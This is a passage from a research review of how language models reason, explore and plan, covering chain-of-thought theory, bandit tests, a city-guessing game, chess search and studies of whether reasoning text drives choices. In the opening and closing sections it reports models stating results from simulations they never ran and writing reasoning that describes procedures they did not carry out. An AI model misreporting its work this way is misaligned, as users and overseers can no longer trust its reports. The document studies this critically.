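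In a harder version, no formula gave the probabilities, so the models had to estimate them by simulation. The models identified simulation as necessary, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

Language models that reason can carry out Bayesian inference when the prompt states the problem fully. This ability differs from the implicit inference that Xie and colleagues described and is closer to what a statistician does with pencil and paper. The result provides little evidence about planning, because the Bayesian program always chose the experiment with the most expected information, a rule that looks only one step ahead.

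### What each written token adds

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much sequential computation it can do in a single forward pass, but after it writes a token, the next pass can read that token and start again from the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 5,000 tokens before acting can therefore carry out up to 500,000 layers of computation in sequence. However, the last layer of one pass can send its result to the first layer of the next only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 tokens to choose from. To use the extra steps well, the model has to write down intermediate results in a form it can use later.

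Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), "chain of thought" being the usual name for written reasoning. The answer depends on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the length of the input:

- If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model gains little. It can solve only problems that a computer could solve with a very small, logarithmic amount of memory.
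- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed set of states can do, such as keeping track of five objects through a long series of swaps.
- If it can grow as any polynomial, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those with polynomial-time solutions, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result.

A transformer can imitate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In the proofs, the transformer typically simulates a simple computer and uses the tokens it writes to record that computer's state and memory.

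These results assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) obtains related results with fixed precision and tests them on four arithmetic problems. On the three that have to be solved step by step, transformers succeeded only when they wrote out the steps. More importantly, the theorems are about what some setting of the weights could do. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorems do not show that training would find those weights.

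If a prompt lists every state, action and probability of a fully observed planning problem, a single forward pass probably cannot always find the best action, but a polynomial amount of written reasoning can in principle. This much reasoning is still not enough for the clause game of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, because Corollary 1 applies both to a time-limited search and to a model that writes a polynomial number of tokens before each move.

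### Bandits and other tests of exploration

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 received a list of past results and immediately chose an arm. In more than 60% of 500-pull runs, it eventually stopped choosing the best arm for the rest of the run.

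The researchers varied the wording, the format of the history and whether the model reasoned first. The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a history summarized as a count and an average for each arm. It then earned about as much as Thompson sampling over 200 pulls. The same prompt with the raw list of results failed. The counts and averages are a sufficient statistic for this bandit, so the model no longer had to compute one from the history. Its failures with the raw list may therefore have come partly from poor tracking, not just poor decisions.

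Newer models do better on the simplest bandits. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three arms and measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, as a share of the largest possible loss. When the arms had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 to 0.16, compared with 0.15 for UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has rarely tried. But this test was easy, because each arm gave the same reward every time, so trying each one once was enough to identify the best.

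The arms' labels also affected performance. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, while Gemini's stayed below 0.28. Austin and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational behaviour, since only the rewards should count, but a Bayesian who expected truthful labels would also start with "Highest" and might reasonably stay there if that expectation was strong enough. The model's prior comes from its training text, where labels are usually meaningful, and differs from the prior the experimenters assumed.

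Reasoning helps less when the task changes over time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated how strongly players favour options they are unsure about. On a ten-round bandit with two fixed arms, more reasoning raised this tendency in o3-mini above the human level. On a 300-round bandit with four arms whose payoffs drifted, both reasoning models they compared showed the tendency much less than people, who also had the lowest regret. GPT-5 explored more than the two other models in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), but still often settled on one option too early. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that adding randomness to the output changes how the choices look but leaves the underlying strategy much the same.

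A bandit score depends on both the quality of the agent's beliefs and the quality of its choices. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, then says which button is biased and is scored only on that answer. To measure how well players gathered evidence, the researchers replaced each final answer with the best possible answer given the results the player had seen. Any remaining shortfall came from pressing the wrong buttons.

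Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at gathering evidence.

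The best rule is to press whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one, so a lack of look-ahead does not obviously explain the models' failures. A model that gives a good final answer can evidently identify that button, but it does not reliably press it while it still has presses left. The models may not have realised that the rule was best, which the researchers confirmed by working backwards through all the beliefs a player could reach. gpt-oss-20b wrote 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for a press, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, but the extra writing did not solve the problem.

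JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found even clearer cases in which reasoning did not help. In one task, the model has 48 chances to measure a hidden curve with several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. Its score is the highest value it finds divided by the curve's maximum. A few lines of code that sample widely and then search near the best point scored 0.97. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 0.72. GPT-5 mini fell from 0.77 with minimal reasoning to 0.58 with medium reasoning, although the still smaller GPT-5 nano improved from 0.31 to 0.48.

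Splitting the budget of 48 measurements into four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.77 to 0.91. A single run could have made the same measurements, so the lower score came from how the model chose them. It tended to stay near the first good point it found.

The tests included none of the strongest language models of late 2026, so the scores do not establish a limit on what language models can do.

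### Question games

In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had a language model try to identify a hidden city, one of the world's 40 largest, by asking yes-or-no questions. A second model answered the questions, and a third removed the cities that each answer ruled out. The player had 30 turns and either saw the list of remaining cities or worked from the conversation alone. For the larger player model, the researchers compared two separately trained versions, one that reasons and one that does not.

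| Model and information | Wins, answering at once | Wins, reasoning first | Turns, answering at once | Turns, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, list shown | 77% | 100% | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, list hidden | 8% | 94% | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, list shown | 100% | 100% | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, list hidden | 10% | 93% | 29.1 | 14.9 |

The gap is far larger when the list is hidden. All the remaining cities are equally likely, so the list is the belief state, and reasoning helps most when the model has to track that state on its own. This can't fully explain the very low scores, because Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that does not reason first, won 81% of games with the list hidden. Something specific to the Qwen models probably made them do so badly without reasoning.

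When the list of cities is shown, the best result is close to perfect. Splitting 40 cities as evenly as possible at every turn takes 5.4 questions on average, plus a turn to name the city if the last question did not name it. Because the player may ask any question, an even split is nearly always the best choice. The game therefore tests whether a model can track the possibilities and think of a good question, but it requires little planning beyond the next question.

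### Chess in words and search in text

Chess players can see the whole board, so the main difficulty is looking ahead. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), reasoning models did best, while models that answered without reasoning struggled to score above 50% against an opponent that moved at random. The strongest model tested reached a rating of 758, about the level of an average online player. The benchmark also tests whether models follow instructions, so a low score may reflect a failure to do that rather than weak chess.

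The older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which simply predicts the next move in a game record, has an estimated rating of about 1700. The two ratings come from different scales, but the difference is large enough to suggest that familiarity with game records can matter more than written reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that no language model was known, as of April 2026, to have reached competition level by reasoning in words, though stronger models have appeared since.

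*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that Google DeepMind trained only on board-game data written as text, so it cannot hold a conversation. The model is a transformer with 2.7 billion weights. In one response it can write out the position after a move, list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and name the best. It learned to make these estimates from those of Stockfish and other game engines. The researchers then added search in two ways.

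In the external version, an ordinary program runs MCTS and calls the model at each new position. The model supplies the evaluations, legal moves and resulting positions, so the program needs no chess rules of its own.

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2988 |
| With 500 simulations | 3131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3209 |
| Stockfish, highest level | 3474 |

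Without search, the model plays about as well as the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which had a rating of 2926 in the same tournament. The ratings are rough because they refer to a list for fast games, and the versions that search were too slow to play at that speed.

In the internal version, the model writes the search tree itself. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how far ahead to look. In a single response, the model lists moves and their values, writes out the resulting positions, evaluates them, and names its choice. Schultz and colleagues trained it to do this on example trees they built using Stockfish's evaluations. In 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, the tree had the requested shape. In one position, the model initially rated a quiet move best, then looked one step further along its top three lines and found the only winning move.

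Playing strength rose as the model wrote more text, up to trees that considered four moves at each position and looked two steps past the first evaluation. Such a tree contains about 20 further positions, compared with up to 2,000 simulations in the external version. The internal results also have a different basis, because the researchers stopped those games once one side had a decisive advantage. They did so because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to run a small search in its own text, but not how this compares with an external search that uses the same amount of computation.

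### Real search or a learned habit

Ordinary language models write their reasoning without a prescribed procedure, and it can be hard to tell what the text contributes. The model may be searching, working out what several actions would lead to and choosing by the results. Or it may have learned to write text that looks like careful reasoning, without using that text to choose. A learned habit can also be a search, as it is when the DeepMind model writes out a tree. The important question is whether later steps use the results recorded in the text.

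The protein experiment is good evidence that language models sometimes use reasoning text as extra computation. Models that could not give the right posterior immediately did so after writing out the likelihoods and multiplying them. In the city game, Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the questions each model had considered in its reasoning and calculated how much information each question would have revealed. The larger model chose the best of its candidates more often, while the smaller one compensated by considering more candidates. Both models compared options before choosing, which is at least a one-step search.

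*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how gpt-oss-20b's choice of move changed as it reasoned. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The prompt showed the whole maze, so the only difficulty was planning the route. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The average probability it gave to its eventual move was 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning text and 0.92 over the last quarter.

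The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, so the model had usually not decided at the start. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from another decision, the model's choice followed the new text. The reasoning text therefore influences the move, but this does not prove that the text describes a search.

The same experiment also supports the other reading. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through the text. When the model stated a decision in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The later text may still serve a purpose, since a person who finds a good move and then checks it would show a similar pattern, but it is a poor guide to when the model decided.

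Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs about the state from its internal activations, and inferred from its behaviour how much it valued each state. After reasoning, its moves fitted these beliefs and values better, even though the beliefs looked less certain. They conclude that reasoning can improve the step from belief to action without sharpening the belief. This part of the evidence is weaker. In new situations, the inferred values predicted only 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after it, and guessing among four moves would give 25%. The beliefs may also have looked less certain only because the position was harder to read from the activations at the end of a long text.

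The best evidence that reasoning text can be empty habit comes from tasks where the text describes a procedure the model does not carry out. In the protein experiment, for example, the model wrote what looked like a simulation report but invented the results. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found something similar on a larger scale. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts. But for reasoning models, the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new or unusual the chosen experiment was, and correlated only weakly with how much it added to the range of options covered. Allowing the models to reason made them choose experiments closer to those they had already tried.
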